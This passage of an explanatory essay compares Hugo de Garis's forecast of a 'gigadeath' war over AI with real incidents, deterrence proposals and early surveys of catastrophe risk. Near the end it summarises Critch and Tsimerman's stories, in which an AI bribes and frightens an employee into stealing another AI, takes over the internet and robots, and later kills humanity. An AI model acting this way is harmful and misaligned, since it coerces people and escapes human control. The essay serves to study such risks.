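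There has been some violence too. In November 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a former member of a protest group, *Wired* reported. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about the danger of human extinction from AI. These events are close to what de Garis predicted, including the choice of target. But he expected organised groups to carry out such attacks, and the best-known protest groups, such as PauseAI, reject violence. One would expect a few attacks by individuals in any angry dispute, and many such disputes never become wars.

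In November 2026 AI leaders quarrelled over something very like species dominance, the question that divides the two sides in de Garis's forecast. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic thought humanity would hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. These positions don't match de Garis's two sides. All three men run organisations that build advanced AI, so a strict Terran would oppose every one of them. None of them makes the Cosmist argument that artilects would be worth the loss of humanity, which de Garis expects to persuade millions.

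The later steps have no counterpart today. No country enforces a ban, no researchers have fled from one, neither camp has an army, and nobody is preparing a purge.

States do have armies, and their rivalry could lead to violence over AI in a different way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government knew this, the paper argues, none would try. It calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

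The reasoning resembles the Terran first strike, since in both one side has to act before the other becomes too strong. But the targets are computers, and an attacker could disable a data centre without killing millions of people. The threat is also meant to stop the race before anyone carries it out. Deterrence might still fail, for example if a government mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, or if a strike on a data centre led to retaliation between nuclear powers. That is a more plausible route to a very large war than an asteroid colony, because the armies and weapons already exist.

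A war between governments that sabotaged each other's AI projects would differ from the one de Garis forecasts, because those governments might all want artilects for themselves. In his forecast, military rivalry keeps the laboratories open while the public turns against them, and the fighting is between people who want artilects and people who oppose building any.

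## How the figure compares with other early estimates of AI catastrophe

Gigadeath is an estimate of how many people would die if there were a war over AI. Most other early forecasts of technological catastrophe are probabilities, usually of human extinction, and nobody can rank a probability against a death toll. Suppose one forecaster says that a war over AI would kill 4 billion people, and another says that AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion. The second forecast amounts to 400 million expected deaths. The first amounts to 40 million if the war has a 1% chance of happening, 400 million at 10%, and 3.6 billion at 90%.

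De Garis gives the probability of his war only in words, from "likely" to "almost certain". He wasn't the first to talk about a war this way. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom repeats a report that John von Neumann was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. That was also a guess, but because Kennedy gave numbers, other people could compare his estimate with their own.

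The killers differ too. Most writers on AI catastrophe worry about what the machines themselves will do, not about people fighting over them.

### Estimates from 1996 to 2003

In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) put the risk of human extinction within 500 years at 40%. He first estimated about 5% after considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, pollution and other dangers, then raised it because of the "doomsday argument". Roughly one in ten of all people ever born is alive today, so if humanity dies out soon, our place in its history is ordinary. If humanity lasts for many more centuries or settles the galaxy, we are among the very earliest people, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Leslie took this as a reason to expect an early end. Raising the estimate from 5% to 40% means treating our position as about 13 times more probable if the end is near than if it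 isn't.

In his book of the same year, Leslie was a little more hopeful and put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes this in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) and complains that Leslie discussed the mathematics of risk at length and then reported only what he felt inclined to say.

Leslie treated AI as one danger among many, though he thought computers were a greater near-term threat than nanotechnology. He noted that several AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody, and that at least one had announced he was working towards it. Their views matched those of de Garis's Cosmists, but Leslie's article doesn't mention anybody going to war with them.

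Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a famous warning about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in the spring of 2000, just as de Garis was starting to use the word "gigadeath". Joy repeated Leslie's estimate of 30%, which people sometimes credit to Joy himself. He also cited Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of coming through, and remarked that neither figure covered the many horrid outcomes short of extinction. Gigadeath is one of those outcomes. Joy shared the Terrans' goal of stopping the most dangerous research, but he wanted scientists to give it up voluntarily, without violence.

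Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, and it covers all causes and has no date. Bostrom also roughly ranked the sudden ways intelligent life could end. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in.

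Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth, or that permanently and drastically limits its potential. This definition gives odd results when applied to the artilect war. A war that killed 4 billion people wouldn't qualify if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent Terran victory probably would, because Bostrom counts it as a disaster if humanity can never develop into something more advanced.

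He also came close to the Terrans' reasoning, but about a different technology. He argued that if a country insisted on developing machines that could build self-copying robots before anyone had a defence against them, other countries would have to stop it, by force if persuasion failed. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people deal with such dangers.

The astronomer Martin Rees gave the gloomiest figure, in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes him as putting the odds that our present civilisation survives the century at "no better than 50-50". In an interview with Vision, *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely everyone would die. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used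 to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, the specialists Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) mistakenly describe his figure as a probability of extinction.

The setback Rees described is closer in scale to gigadeath than anything Leslie or Bostrom described. But he was thinking mainly of individuals and small groups with powerful new technology. He called information technology benign because it improves people's lives without using more raw materials.

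The table compares these estimates with de Garis's and with two medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Only one of the probabilities is about AI alone.

| Source | Event | Cause | Period | Probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis | Billions of deaths | War between people over AI | Late 21st century | None; "likely" to "almost certain" | Graph of past wars |
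| Leslie, article | Extinction | All causes | 500 years | 40% | Judgement and doomsday argument |
| Leslie, book | Extinction | All causes | 500 years | 30% or more | Judgement |
| Joy | Extinction | All causes | Not stated | None of his own | Quotes Leslie and Kurzweil |
| Bostrom | Existential disaster | All causes | Not stated | At least 25% | Judgement |
| Rees | Setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | All causes | 21st century | 50% | Judgement |
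| Sandberg and Bostrom | At least a billion deaths | Superintelligent AI | By 2100 | 5% | Median of a survey |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | At least a billion deaths | All wars | By 2100 | 30% | Median of a survey |

### The 2008 survey

The survey is the best early comparison for de Garis's figure, because it asked separately about a billion deaths from AI and a billion deaths from war. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, circulated it informally at a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of each kind of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered. These are some of the medians:

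| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

For AI, the median estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, apparently because respondents thought a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For war, the median falls from 30% for a billion deaths to 4% for extinction. So when respondents imagined a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors, they mostly had war in mind.

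The artilect war could come under either heading, though it fits better under war because people do the killing. The survey had no question about how much of the danger of war came from disputes over AI. Respondents could add risks of their own, and the suggestions Sandberg and Bostrom list include a totalitarian world government, genocide, and attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, but not a war over whether to build AI.

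The 30% estimate for war gives some support to de Garis, since it is several times higher than the odds researchers get from the record of past wars. But it counts the combined deaths from all wars over 92 years, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most. The estimate also cannot be used to test his claim that a major war would usually kill billions, because someone could agree with that and still answer 30% if they thought a major war was unlikely.

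Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They also warned about the availability heuristic (judging an event more likely because examples come easily to mind) and unpacking bias (giving a risk more weight once somebody spells out its parts).

Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a survey at a conference may influence one another, and that calculations combining medians can be unreliable. For example, dividing the 4% median for extinction through war by the 30% median for a billion deaths doesn't give a reliable estimate of the chance that such a war would kill everybody, because the two medians may come from different people.

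### What later forecasters did differently

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. All the sources on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They treat risk as probability multiplied by severity, so a death toll without a probability is an incomplete estimate of risk. They also recommend more structured ways of asking experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again.

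In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. In a world of 10 billion people that is a billion deaths, so their threshold is almost the same as the lowest toll that would count as gigadeath.

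*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' about 2%. De Garis's "almost certain" for a war over AI is far higher than even the experts' 20% for all causes.

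Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. The disagreement was especially large over AI.

Checking the shorter-term forecasts hasn't shown whom to believe either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

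The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are dated and may well be too low. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That matches the 2008 median for extinction, although the 2023 question was broader and had no deadline.

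### War over AI as a category today

Risk researchers still write about people fighting over AI, but they rarely treat a war between its supporters and opponents as a separate danger. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They illustrate each possibility with a story but give no probabilities.

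The story about AI's own intentions includes a war much like de Garis's. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI for it. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent but less than half of humanity accept them as a government. The rest refuse, and a world war between the two camps kills a large portion of humanity.

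The main difference is the order of events. De Garis's Terrans attack before artilects exist, to prevent a later war against them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machines have already taken over, so the people who resist are fighting the war the Terrans wanted to prevent. The humans who side with the machines win with their help. The dispute between the two camps is also different, since it is over whether to obey machines that are already in charge.

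The endings also differ. In the 2025 story, the people who survive the war live pleasantly under AI rule until the machines no longer need human workers and kill them all for raw materials.

In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, people do the killing, as they do in de Garis's forecast. Robotics companies with their own mines, factories and robot fleets fight their governments in what amounts to a global civil war. One company releases a lethal disease, keeps the vaccine for its staff and tries to use it to bargain, but the bargaining fails and most people die. Like the Cosmists on their asteroid, the company is a small group with advanced technology that threatens everyone else because it fears destruction. But the companies are fighting for independence from the state, whereas de Garis's war is over whether godlike machines should be built at all.

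Critch and Tsimerman don't cite de Garis, and neither do Beard and colleagues in their notes. He would have been hard to include in a review of probabilities. In their 2015 survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy do cite his prediction that disagreement over building AI will lead to open warfare. They compare it with an argument by the lawyer George Annas and colleagues, who wanted to ban genetic engineering because they feared it would lead to war between modified and unmodified humans.
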